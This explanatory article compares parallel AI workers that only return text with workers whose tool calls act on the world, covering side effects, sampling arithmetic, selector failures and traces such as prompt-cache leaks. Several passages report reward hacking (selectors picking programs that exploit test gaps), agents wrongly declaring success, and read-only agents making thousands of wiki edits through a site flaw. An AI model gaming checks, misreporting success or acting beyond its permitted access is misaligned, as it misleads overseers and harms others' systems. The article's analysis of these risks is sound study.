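# Parallel AI workers that act on the world and parallel AI workers that only compute

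## Parallel workers, tools and side effects

Parallel AI workers are instances of a language model, a program that generates text, running at the same time on one job. A person or another model gives each worker its task. Some workers only return text, while others can use tools to search files, edit code, send messages or spend money. AI companies now sell systems that start dozens or hundreds of workers for a single request.

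Suppose a shop owes a customer a refund, and the owner asks an AI system for the email. If twenty workers each write a draft, the owner can read the drafts, send one and discard the rest. If each worker can also send its email, the customer may receive all twenty before anyone has compared two of them. If the emails promise different amounts, the shop has to sort out the conflicting promises, and picking the best email afterwards doesn't change what the customer received.

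One argument holds that giving parallel workers tools that send, delete, buy or deploy creates a new kind of risk, while adding more workers that only write text at most changes the amount of risk. When workers only produce text, whoever picks the result also decides what reaches the world, so the extra workers only add cost. When workers have such tools, each action takes effect as soon as it is taken, even if nobody uses that worker's result. The workers can then interfere with each other, take actions that can't be undone, and together do something nobody would have approved as a whole.

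Discarded text may leave more behind than the wastebasket comparison suggests. Where workers do act, a system can hold their actions back until someone has chosen which to carry out, or let each worker act on a copy. A single worker that tries twenty times in a row can also send twenty emails, so it isn't clear how much of the trouble comes from running in parallel. Some of it does, because a worker on its twentieth try normally has a record of the earlier tries, while twenty workers that start at the same moment don't.

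OpenAI's advice to developers is consistent with the argument about risk but does not go as far. Its guide to running several agents (its word for workers) through the Responses API, an interface for calling its models from other software, recommends a single agent where several "would contend over the same mutable resource", meaning something that each of them can change. This is guidance on when parallel work is worthwhile, and it covers only conflicts of this kind.

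### How a model becomes a worker

A language model takes text in and puts text out. It cannot send an email by itself. A surrounding program, which engineers often call a harness, turns it into a worker by running a loop:

1. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, with a description of each.
2. The model produces either an answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as "send email" with an address and a message.
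3. The program runs the tool and adds whatever came back to the text the model has already received.
4. The program runs the model again, and keeps going until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

OpenAI's interface labels the request "function_call", and the developer's application must execute it and return a matching "function_call_output". OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes a managed version of this loop, in which OpenAI runs the harness and the harness sends tool calls to a sandbox (an enclosed computing environment).

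When a model makes a tool call to send an email, it only produces text, and nothing is sent until a program executes the call. The model may produce nearly the same words in both versions of the refund job, but the code around it differs. Developers can have that code run a check, wait, or ask for approval before it executes a call.

### Orchestrators and fan-out

An *orchestrator* is the model or program that starts workers, gives them tasks and uses their results. *Fan-out* means starting many workers at once, and *N* is the number of workers started.

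Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, uses the usual arrangement. The user talks to one instance of the model Claude, which acts as the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that Claude writes each worker a message summarizing its task. A standard worker's context, the text the model can see, starts fresh, without the user's conversation or the files Claude has already read. The worker runs its own loop of tool calls and returns a summary. The search results and file contents it read stay in its own context.

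OpenAI's version gives the main model built-in actions to create, message, wait for and interrupt workers. The main model then combines their answers into a final response. An orchestrator can also be an ordinary program. In what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, Claude writes a script that starts the workers, waits for them and holds their intermediate results, so that only the final answer returns to Claude's context.

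In all of these designs, the workers return text to the orchestrator. If a worker uses a tool to email a customer, the orchestrator receives at most a description of what was sent, and deleting that description does not unsend the email. If a worker leaves an action out of its summary, an orchestrator that reads only the summary has no sign that the action happened.

The number of workers has grown quickly. In November 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, in *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, described running one prompt in six terminal windows, each on a different software project, as "probably my most extreme case of parallel agents yet". A year later, Anthropic documents a default limit of 20 workers running at once in a Claude Code session, and workers can start their own workers, down to three layers below the main conversation. OpenAI's default in the Responses API is 3, which developers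 can raise with no fixed upper limit. The default in its Agents API is 6, according to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*. In August 2026 *Agent Swarm*, a help page from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a maximum of 300 parallel workers and more than 4,000 tool calls for one task, up from 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls in January.

Most of these figures limit how many workers run at the same time, not how many run in total, and Claude Code has no limit on the total for a session. When workers act on the world, the total matters at least as much. A session that never has more than twenty workers running at once can still issue two hundred refunds and contact all two hundred customers.

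### Side effects, purity and idempotence

Programmers used the term *side effect* long before language models. For a parallel worker, it means a change outside the worker that remains after the orchestrator receives or discards the result. Sending the refund email is a side effect, but composing its text is not. Some side effects are easier to overlook, such as a background command that can keep running after a Claude Code worker finishes its turn.

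A *pure function* has no side effects and always gives the same output for the same input. For example, the larger of 3 and 5 is always 5, and working that out changes nothing.

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it makes no further change. Marking an order as "refunded" a second time leaves the order unchanged. Adding $40 to the customer's balance is not idempotent, because a second call adds another $40.

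Idempotence would solve part of the problem in the refund job. If twenty workers all mark the same order as refunded, the nineteen repeats change nothing. But idempotence only protects against repeats of the same call, and workers that reason separately may make different calls. If each of the twenty sets the refund to its own estimate of a fair amount, each call is idempotent, but the final amount depends on which worker went last. An idempotent call can also do harm the first time it runs. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion has no further effect, but the first may destroy the only copy.

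A language model is not a pure function in the programmer's full sense. Companies normally run models with some randomness in the choice of each next piece of text, so the same prompt gives different drafts. This randomness is the reason to ask for twenty drafts, since there would be no point in choosing among identical ones. Drawing several results for one task and keeping one, or combining them by vote, is called *sampling*. The test, model or person that picks is called the *selector*.

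A *pure worker* is a worker whose only product is the result it returns. An *acting worker* is one whose tool calls have side effects. A pure worker doesn't have to give the same answer every time. For example, one that reads a price list can give a different answer after the prices change. The programming language Fortran uses "pure" in a similar way. A programmer can declare a procedure "pure" to rule out side effects, without promising that it will always return the same value.

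OpenAI gives an example of each setup. In one, two workers each review a set of release notes that the user pasted into the request, and the main model combines their findings. The workers have no configured tools or computing environment, so they can only produce text. In the other, the workers examine a repository (a project's store of code and documents) on a machine that the developer supplies. They share files with the main model and inherit its command-line tools and its credentials for outside services. They are still told only to read and report, but the setup doesn't prevent them from doing more, so avoiding side effects depends on their following that instruction.

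Tool names don't reliably show whether a worker is pure. Claude Code comes with a worker called Explore for searching code, which cannot use the tools for writing and editing files. Anthropic also shows developers how to define a worker that lacks those two tools but can still use the command line, and a command can write to a file too. In another of Anthropic's examples, a worker should only read a database, so the developer adds a script that inspects each command and blocks those that would change data. Whether a worker is pure depends on everything its tools can reach. Even workers that only read or write text may leave traces, such as records on the servers they query, which deserve separate treatment.

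### Repeated attempts and divided work

Fan-out has two uses that are easy to run together. In *repeated attempts*, many workers try the same task and the selector keeps one result. A worker's attempt whose result nobody keeps is a *discarded branch*. In *divided work*, each worker does a different part of the task and the orchestrator keeps every part. The refund job comes out differently in each case:

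| | Workers only return text | Workers can send email |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty attempts at one refund email | The owner sends one email and discards nineteen drafts | One customer may get twenty emails |
| Twenty customers, one worker for each | The owner has twenty drafts to check and send | Twenty customers get one email each |

The damage is clearest when acting workers make repeated attempts at the same task, because nineteen of the twenty emails are unwanted side effects. In divided work the owner wants all twenty emails sent, and if all goes well the same number goes out whether the owner or the workers send them. But the workers' tools affect when the emails can be checked. If the workers only write drafts, the owner can notice before sending that all twenty misquote the refund policy, whereas if the workers send the emails themselves, the customers may notice first. So the part of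 the argument about selection making the losing results harmless applies to repeated attempts. For divided work the argument has to rest on conflict, accumulation and irreversible actions.

Current products support both repeated attempts and divided work. Anthropic suggests using dynamic workflows to draft a difficult plan from several independent angles, or to convert 500 files from one form to another. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a Claude Code command, "/batch", that splits one large change among 5 to 30 workers. Each worker submits its part as a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding tool Codex, describes a feature that starts a worker for every row of a spreadsheet and collects the results in a new spreadsheet.

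Similarity between tasks doesn't show whether a fan-out is making several attempts at one task or producing several results that are all needed. Moonshot AI had twenty workers rewrite the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, each in a different literary style. The user had asked for all twenty versions, so there was nothing to discard.

The orchestrator's plan doesn't settle the matter either. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen workers built a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. At one stage, every worker had the job of getting the Linux operating system to compile and start. Although they were supposed to be dividing up the project, they all ran into the same first bug and made overlapping fixes, so the extra workers did not help. The remedy was to let GCC, an established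 compiler, handle most of the Linux files, so that each worker had a different handful of files to test and a different failure to fix.

A worker's task can also be repeated if the worker fails. Anthropic explains that in a dynamic workflow, a worker restarts automatically, up to five times, if its output stops arriving for long enough. The new attempt gets the original prompt but not the transcript of the stalled attempt, and any files the stalled attempt changed stay changed. Side effects that a failed or discarded attempt leaves in place are its *residue*. Anthropic mentions only files here, but the same sequence would be worse if the worker could send emails. If a refund worker stalled just after emailing a customer, its replacement would start from the same instruction, with nothing in its context to show that the email had been sent.

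## Choosing one result or adding up every action

Write W for the state of the world before a job starts, including the customer's inbox, the shop's bank balance and the files on its server. Suppose N pure workers return the results y1, y2 and so on up to yN. The selector then produces

result = select(y1, y2, …, yN)

and the world is still W. It changes once, when someone releases the result. A vote that merges several answers into one fits the same formula.

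Now give the workers tools. Write A1 for everything that worker 1's tool calls change, A2 for worker 2's changes, and so on. When all the workers have finished,

new world = W after A1, A2, …, AN

The formula no longer includes the selector, because choosing among the workers' reports doesn't undo any of their actions. It also simplifies a real run, in which the workers' individual tool calls can interleave.

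### The chance of at least one success

People sample because extra attempts raise the chance that one of them is right. Let q be the chance that a single worker solves the task, so that it fails with probability 1 − q. If the workers fail independently, all N fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

A worker that succeeds one time in twenty is not much use alone, but 100 such workers have a 99.4% chance of at least one success if their results are independent. The user benefits only if the selector also recognizes the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, attaches both conditions to the formula behind this figure. It calls the second "oracle selection", meaning a selector that never misses a correct result.

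*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Coverage was far lower because some issues are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms that the chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts, but that the average improves much more slowly because a small fraction of problems are very hard. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the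 average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage, and that real coverage is lower whenever successes are correlated.

Later work has also found large gains, though not everywhere. In *VerilogMonkey*, Niu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. On one benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 75% of the problems with one sample and 95% with 512. Hundreds of samples cost between 4 cents and $10 per problem.

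That comparison gives the parallel workers far more computing than the single one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) held total computing fixed and compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting the computing among ten attempts raised the share of problems solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and from 50% to 78% on a set of medical questions. The gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points on two software benchmarks and one in mathematics, where the models used tools in a persistent computing environment. Newer models also tended to gain less, and on the mathematics problems three of them did worse with ten attempts than with one.

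Repeated attempts helped least on the tasks where workers had tools. A likely reason is that each attempt at such a task needs a lot of computing before it makes progress. Splitting the budget began to help at about 23,000 tokens (pieces of text) on the medical questions, but only at several million on the tool-using tasks. This weakens the case for repeated attempts by acting workers, even without counting their side effects.

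All of these figures measure coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Choosing the right attempt is harder. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44% by going from 100 samples to 10,000. Over the same range, picking answers by vote or with a reward model, a second model that scores them, only improved accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick point out that a vote picks the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more samples only make the vote more certain to pick it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found the same problem in workers with tools. Coverage on coding and tool-use tasks kept rising up to 16 attempts, but none of the selectors closed the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers.

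### The chance of at least one harmful action

Now let p be the chance that a worker takes a harmful action, and suppose for simplicity that each worker acts once. The same steps give the chance of at least one harmful action among N workers:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The average number of harmful actions is Np. With p = 0.001, or one harmful action in a thousand:

| Actions | Chance of at least one harmful action | Average number of harmful actions |
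|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 4 |

The value of N in the last row is close to the number of tool calls that Moonshot AI allows for a single task, although many of those would be searches and other calls with no lasting effect. If each worker takes several actions, N has to be the number of actions rather than the number of workers.

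The chance of at least one harmful output and the average number of harmful outputs are nearly equal while Np is small, but the gap widens as Np grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have none and others have several.

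Workers rarely all have the same p. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own chance of a bad output. To find the chance of at least one bad output, they multiply together the chances that each query goes well and subtract the product from 1. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest chances, which a small test is likely to miss. Even when p is the same for every action, a test of 1,000 actions with p = 0.001 will find nothing wrong 37% of the time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest chances grow as the number of queries rises. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value.

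The harmful outputs in that misuse study were text, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They still add up because each answer goes to a user. A chat service that answers a million people releases a million results, which add up just as a million tool calls do. The total depends on how many results take effect, and a tool call is one way for that to happen.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistake, the chance of at least one harmful action is lower than the formula gives, but the average number of harmful actions is still Np, so when any occur, there are more of them on average.

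### When the selector picks the flaw

Adding pure workers can increase the risk of a flawed result, even though the selector discards all but one. Suppose 1% of candidates have a flaw that makes the selector score them above all others. For example, a program might pass the tests by exploiting a gap in them. With one candidate, the chance of keeping a flawed result is 1%, but with 100 it rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, because the selector picks a flawed candidate whenever there is at least one.

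This is the same formula as for harmful actions, so it isn't true that extra pure workers only add cost. How much they add to the risk depends on the selector:

| How the selector treats the flaw | Chance that the kept result is flawed, N = 100 |
|---|---|
| Scores it highest | 63% |
| Does not notice it | 1% |
| Rejects it whenever it has a sound alternative | Practically zero |

If 100 workers that act on the world each have an independent 1% chance of taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one does is 63%. The selector can't reduce this chance because it chooses a result only after the workers have acted.

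Researchers call the flaw-seeking case *reward hacking* or over-optimization. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* why a selector's average accuracy is a poor guide to this problem. When a selector keeps the highest-scoring of 64 candidates, that candidate ranks in the top 1% of the model's possible answers by score about half the time. A scoring flaw confined to that top 1% barely changes the selector's average accuracy, but it can determine which answers users receive.

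The problem was uncommon in their data. They examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, and in six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code. In the worst case, going from 1 candidate to 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how more candidates can help at first and hurt later. Right answers may score higher on average while the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few candidates, the higher average wins. With many, the highest score of all probably belongs to a wrong answer that got lucky. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

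N = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. A modest change in the selector's errors can therefore determine whether it makes sense to take 100 samples.

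Experiments show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as standard selection chose among more samples, but it kept rising with a more cautious scoring method. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked them with stricter ones. They assigned a benefit of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each accepted program that was wrong. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was greater than 1, the best number for some weaker models was zero.

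The selector lets through at most one flawed result, so a person can check that one result instead of all N before it takes effect. When workers act on the world, a harmful action has already happened by the time anyone can check it, and there may be more than one. A human reviewer may also miss a flaw that the selector missed, but the reviewer can use a different test, as Stroebl and colleagues did with their stricter tests.

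This advantage depends on a pause between choosing and acting. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, tested a system in which a model proposes several plans for its next step on a computer screen, a judge picks one, and another model carries it out. The rejected plans never affect the computer, but the chosen one takes effect immediately, so if the judge chooses badly, nobody is there to catch the mistake.

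The same concern applies to robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies the choice among candidate actions for models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One remedy it tests is to choose at random among the high-scoring candidates, favoring the better ones, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. With 75 candidates, this helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both task success and safety under every kind of error.

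### Three properties that sampling relies on

When workers are pure, people can ignore most of what happens inside a fan-out because of three properties:

1. **A discarded attempt can be erased.** Someone can return the world to the state it would have had if the worker had never run.
2. **Order does not matter.** A1 followed by A2 leaves the same world as A2 followed by A1, and likewise for any other pair of workers.
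3. **Workers that are safe alone are safe together.** If each worker's changes would leave an acceptable world on their own, all of them together do too.

Pure workers have these properties trivially because they change nothing, apart from any traces they leave. But they are safe together only until someone releases their results. A shop with $500 for refunds can afford any one of twenty drafts that each promise $40, but sending all twenty commits it to $800. With pure workers, the owner can at least add up the refunds before sending any drafts.

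Workers' actions can have one of these properties without another: their order doesn't matter, they are safe together, or they can be undone. The twenty $40 refunds add up to the same total in any order, but they are not safe together. If two workers set different prices for the same product, the order matters, although the owner can change the price again. The order of two emails to different customers may not matter, but neither email can be unsent.

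Workers that use tools can still have these properties. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran teams of four workers that improved programs by editing files. The surrounding software saved every version with its score. Three times in each run, it discarded everything except the best version and started all four workers afresh from it. In 32 of 36 cases, the team found a new best version in the next round. The workers' tools had side effects, but the edits stayed inside workspaces that the software could discard.

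The kind of risk changes when a worker's action has an effect that whoever discards the attempt can't undo, or that combines badly with other workers' effects. Whether workers have tools is too crude a test for this.

### Which losses come from tools and which from parallelism

Comparing one worker with many, and pure workers with acting ones, separates the two influences:

| | Can a discarded attempt be erased? | Can order cause trouble? | Can safe steps add up to an unsafe total? |
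|---|---|---|---|
| One pure worker | Yes | No | No |
| Many pure workers | Yes | No | Only if someone releases several results |
| One acting worker | Often not | Yes, but it takes its actions one at a time | Yes, but it can keep a running total |
| Many acting workers | Often not, with up to N attempts to erase | Yes, and no worker controls the order | Yes, and perhaps no worker knows the total |

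Even a single worker loses the ability to erase a bad attempt once it uses tools that act on the world. It can't unsend a bad email, and parallelism only multiplies the number of attempts that need cleaning up. Serious problems with the order of actions require both tools and parallelism. A single worker can also do things in a foolish order, but it can see the state its last action left behind, whereas one of several parallel workers may act on a price that another has just changed.

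Actions can add up to an unsafe total whether one worker or many take them, but parallel workers don't automatically have a running total. A single worker issuing refunds from a $500 budget can notice after the twelfth that it has spent $480. Twenty workers that start together each see that nothing has been spent, so together they can exceed the budget. To fix this, someone has to build a shared counter.

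Using many pure workers instead of one preserves all of the properties, but it gives an exploitable selector more flawed results to choose from. The claim that tools change the kind of risk is therefore stronger than the claim that parallel text generation is harmless.

### One worker that acts N times

One objection is that the arithmetic for harmful actions doesn't depend on parallelism. A single worker that takes 1,000 actions in a row, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, also has a 63% chance of taking at least one harmful action and takes one on average. On this view, the risk comes from the number of actions and is the same whether they happen in a minute or a month.

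The objection is correct about the chance that anything goes wrong, but weaker about how much goes wrong, because someone can stop a sequence partway through. Suppose there are 10,000 actions, each with a probability p = 0.001 of being harmful. If they all start at once, an average of 10 are harmful. If they happen one at a time and someone stops the worker at its first harmful action, the average is just under 1.

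People don't notice everything, so let d be the chance that someone notices a harmful action at once and stops the worker. An action takes place only if nobody has stopped the worker before it. Adding up the chances over the whole sequence gives an average of

[1 − (1 − dp)^N] / d

harmful actions. If people notice only half of them, the average is about 2, still far below 10. If nobody is watching, d is practically zero and the average goes back to 10, so the sequence has no advantage.

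A parallel run also doesn't have to start everything at once. If the orchestrator starts the 10,000 actions in batches of 100 and someone checks each batch before the next, the average number of harmful actions is about 1.05, assuming the check catches any harm. With batches of 1,000, it is about 1.6. Working in sequence helps mainly because it provides places to stop, and batches provide those without giving up much speed.

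Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between stops. Experienced users also let it act without their approval at each step more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users. Across a wider sample of tool calls from Anthropic's customers, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call in isolation, so these figures don't show whether people supervise parallel workers as closely as single ones.

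The objection also assumes that p stays the same across actions. For a single worker it often won't, because the worker normally has a record of what it has already done. The twenty workers in the refund job send duplicate emails because they lack such a record. This can happen without any worker making a mistake, since each email would have been fine on its own. The harm comes directly from running the workers side by side, and the formula for independent accidents doesn't describe it.

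A record of earlier work can also make a worker's results worse. Tan and colleagues found that workers with long histories made smaller and smaller edits, as if anchored to their past attempts. At equal cost, four separate workers beat one long-running worker on three of four tasks. Lee and Choi raised the limit on a single worker's steps from 15 to 100 and saw little improvement in most models. Fewer runs ended because the worker ran out of steps, but more ended with it wrongly declaring success, and it often spent the extra steps continuing a mistaken approach. A single worker's errors can therefore persist longer than those of workers that start fresh.

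## What discarded samples and read-only workers leave behind

Sampling changes the world even before anyone releases a result, although the formula for it keeps the world at W until then. Twenty drafts of a refund email use electricity, appear on a bill and pass through a provider's computers, which may keep copies. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues point out in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that computing of any kind leaves physical effects beyond its output. People have recovered secret keys by measuring a device's power use, electromagnetic radiation or noise. The useful version of the premise is that a discarded sample leaves no trace that matters, which has to be checked one trace at a time.

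### Bills, electricity and stored text

The most certain trace is the money spent. The nineteen losing drafts are still billed, but the person who pays is normally the one who chose the number of workers, and can set a limit beforehand. The bill may also rise more slowly than the number of workers. With *prompt caching*, providers can store the work of processing a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models. If twenty workers start from the same long prompt and nineteen get the discount, reading it costs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as much as for one worker, not 20 times. Workers that start at the same instant may miss the discount because no earlier request has filled the cache yet.

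Workers that only compute still affect other people through their electricity use, which produces emissions and adds to demand on the grid. Workers that act on the world use electricity too, so this effect doesn't distinguish the two kinds of worker.

Stored text can matter more. A losing draft may stay in the shop's or the provider's logs, depending on their settings and contracts. The shop may well want to keep the losing drafts, since it can't find out why the selector chose badly without them. A stored draft does harm only if something else happens, such as a leak.

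Training is another such step. One common method takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and adjusts the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely, so the rejected answer is training data too. If the selector favors answers with some flaw, training on its choices can teach the model that flaw, which will then appear in answers to people who had nothing to do with the original job. But a developer has to decide to train on the transcripts, and can inspect or filter them first.

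### Processors that discard wrong guesses

Chip designers relied on being able to discard work harmlessly long before anyone sampled from language models. A processor's next step often depends on a value that can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from memory. Instead of waiting, the processor saves a checkpoint, guesses which way the program will go and carries on. It keeps the work if the guess was right; otherwise it discards the work and returns to the checkpoint. This is called *speculative execution*, and it resembles sampling because the processor does work before it is clear whether that work will be needed.

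Kocher and colleagues showed that a processor's wrong guesses can leak data, on processors from Intel and AMD and on others built to ARM's design. Engineers had assumed that wrong guesses didn't affect security, because the processor restored the program's state afterward. But it did not restore its *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Data arrives sooner from the cache than from main memory, so a program could time its own requests to work out what the discarded steps had accessed. The researchers used this method to read the entire memory of a test program that they were not supposed to be able to read.

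At one level of description, the processor did what its designers had promised. *SMoTherSpectre* (2019) distinguishes the *architectural* state, which a program is supposed to be able to see, from the *microarchitectural* state of the machinery underneath. A discarded operation can change the microarchitectural state without changing the architectural state, so a proof that the architectural state is unchanged does not rule out changes underneath. Kocher and colleagues concluded that a sound fix would need hardware and software makers to agree on which parts of a processor's state may leak.

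Early defenses cleaned up the cache after the processor detected a wrong guess. *GhostMinion* (2021) describes a cache designed to stop discarded work from leaving measurable traces.

### Caches that reveal earlier prompts

Prompt caching has a similar weakness. A model starts answering sooner when the provider has already processed the opening of the prompt. If customers share a cache, one customer can sometimes tell from a fast response that another recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

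*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers compared response times for prompts that might be cached with times for new random prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in a hundred million tests. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. OpenAI was one of the seven because of a model that turns text into numbers for search, but its chat model shared a cache only within an organization. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

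Those changes did not end all sharing between customers. In late 2025 Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. He then sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' prompts to many providers under its own account. Sharing reappeared at all three, though at OpenAI in only 4.8% of the tests. It disappeared when customers supplied their own credentials. The providers had kept separate accounts apart, as they said they did, but OpenRouter's customers all reached them through the same account.

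For the refund job, this trace hardly depends on whether drafts are discarded, because the cache holds the prompt either way and twenty attempts at one email share one prompt. When a worker runs in a loop, its later prompts include its own earlier text, so parts of a discarded attempt can enter the cache. Even then, an outsider can learn a secret from the discarded attempt only if it contains one and they guess the opening text and test the guess before the cache entry expires.

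### Rejected drafts that someone reads or runs

A losing draft can also influence the job it was part of. In a vote, every sample helps decide the result, including the minority answers. If a model reads all twenty drafts to select one, the nineteen it rejects are also part of its input. Suppose one draft wrongly states that the shop refunds shipping costs. The orchestrator may pick a different draft and still repeat the claim in its next message to the customer, because the losing draft remains in its context.

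It is unclear how often this happens here, but Tan and colleagues saw anchoring in workers with long histories, which suggests that earlier text can have an effect even when it wasn't selected. A simple precaution is to have a separate program or model instance choose the winning draft and pass only that to the orchestrator. This keeps the losing drafts out of later steps, although they can still influence the choice.

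Some selectors have to run the candidates. A test must execute a program to check whether it works, and a program that deletes files will delete them during the test, whatever score it gets. The model that wrote the program had no tools and only produced text, but the selector turned that text into an action by running it. Of all the traces a discarded sample can leave, this is the closest to what an acting worker leaves. "Pure" therefore has to describe the whole path from the prompt to the chosen result, including the test.

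### What the web counts as a safe request

Read-only workers are a middle case. They use tools, and someone else's computer has to respond, but they don't ask it to change anything.

Web software has had a name for read-only requests for decades. The current standard, *RFC 9110* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), calls a type of request *safe* if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the sender neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET, which browsers use to fetch pages, is safe, while POST, which can submit an order form, is not. One purpose of the distinction is to let automated programs follow links without causing harm.

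The definition depends on what the sender asks for, so a safe request can still change something. The standard gives the example of a server that logs every request. Those requests are safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails. Following an advertising link is also safe, although it may charge the advertiser. A badly built site may even delete a page when someone opens a certain address. The standard sensibly makes the site's owner responsible for preventing this, but that doesn't restore a page that has already been deleted.

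Reading a page can also set off requests that aren't safe. Many pages contain scripts that run when a browser displays them, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* notes that these scripts cause Google's crawlers, which read pages for its search engine, to occasionally send types of requests meant for changing or deleting things. Giving workers only read access also doesn't guarantee that they will only read. Business Today (2026) reported that AI agents with only read access to the internet made more than 15,000 edits to a wiki through a flaw in the site.

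A safe request can also disclose information, because it contains the question being asked. If a refund worker searches the web for a customer's name and complaint, the search company receives both. A GET request normally carries its question in the address, which servers often log. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that tens of thousands of requests to one university page left agents' queries, and one user's access key, in a log that anyone could read. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines a safe request that carries the question in its body. This keeps the question out of logs that record only addresses, but the server still receives it.

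This kind of disclosure happens as part of the worker's normal job, whereas a cache entry reveals information only to an attacker who measures response times. The disclosure also happens in every branch. If twenty workers research the same complaint on different sites, twenty sites may learn of it, and choosing one worker's report doesn't withdraw the questions the other nineteen sent.

### How reading adds up

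Requests also use capacity that other people need. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a server that can handle m requests a second and receives r of them takes an average of

1 / (m − r) seconds

to answer each one. Suppose it can handle 100 a second and ordinary visitors send 50, so that the average is 20 milliseconds. One worker that sends two requests a second raises it to 21, which nobody will notice. Twenty such workers raise it to 100 milliseconds. With 25, requests arrive as fast as the server can deal with them, and the queue grows without limit.

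The last step assumes that the workers keep up their pace. A worker that waits for each response before sending another request will slow down when the server does. It never has more than one request outstanding, but twenty such workers can have twenty between them, so sites limit simultaneous connections as well as speed. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked automated readers to use at most two connections at a time for its media files. Twenty workers running at once would break that rule even if each one stayed within it. The workers may also use up a quota that they share with the rest of the shop's software, leaving none for an urgent request.

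Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia projects had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots produced about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. If the two figures cover the same traffic, an automated page view is about three and a half times as likely as a human one to be resource-intensive.

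The difference comes from another cache. Wikimedia keeps popular pages in data centers near its readers, and people tend to read the same popular pages. Bots read unpopular pages too, so more of their requests go to the main data centers. This suggests that parallel workers can put more load on a site by dividing up the reading than by repeating it, which reverses the usual comparison. Twenty attempts at the same question may fetch the same few pages, which adds little load, whereas twenty workers that divide up a site will request pages nobody has requested in months.

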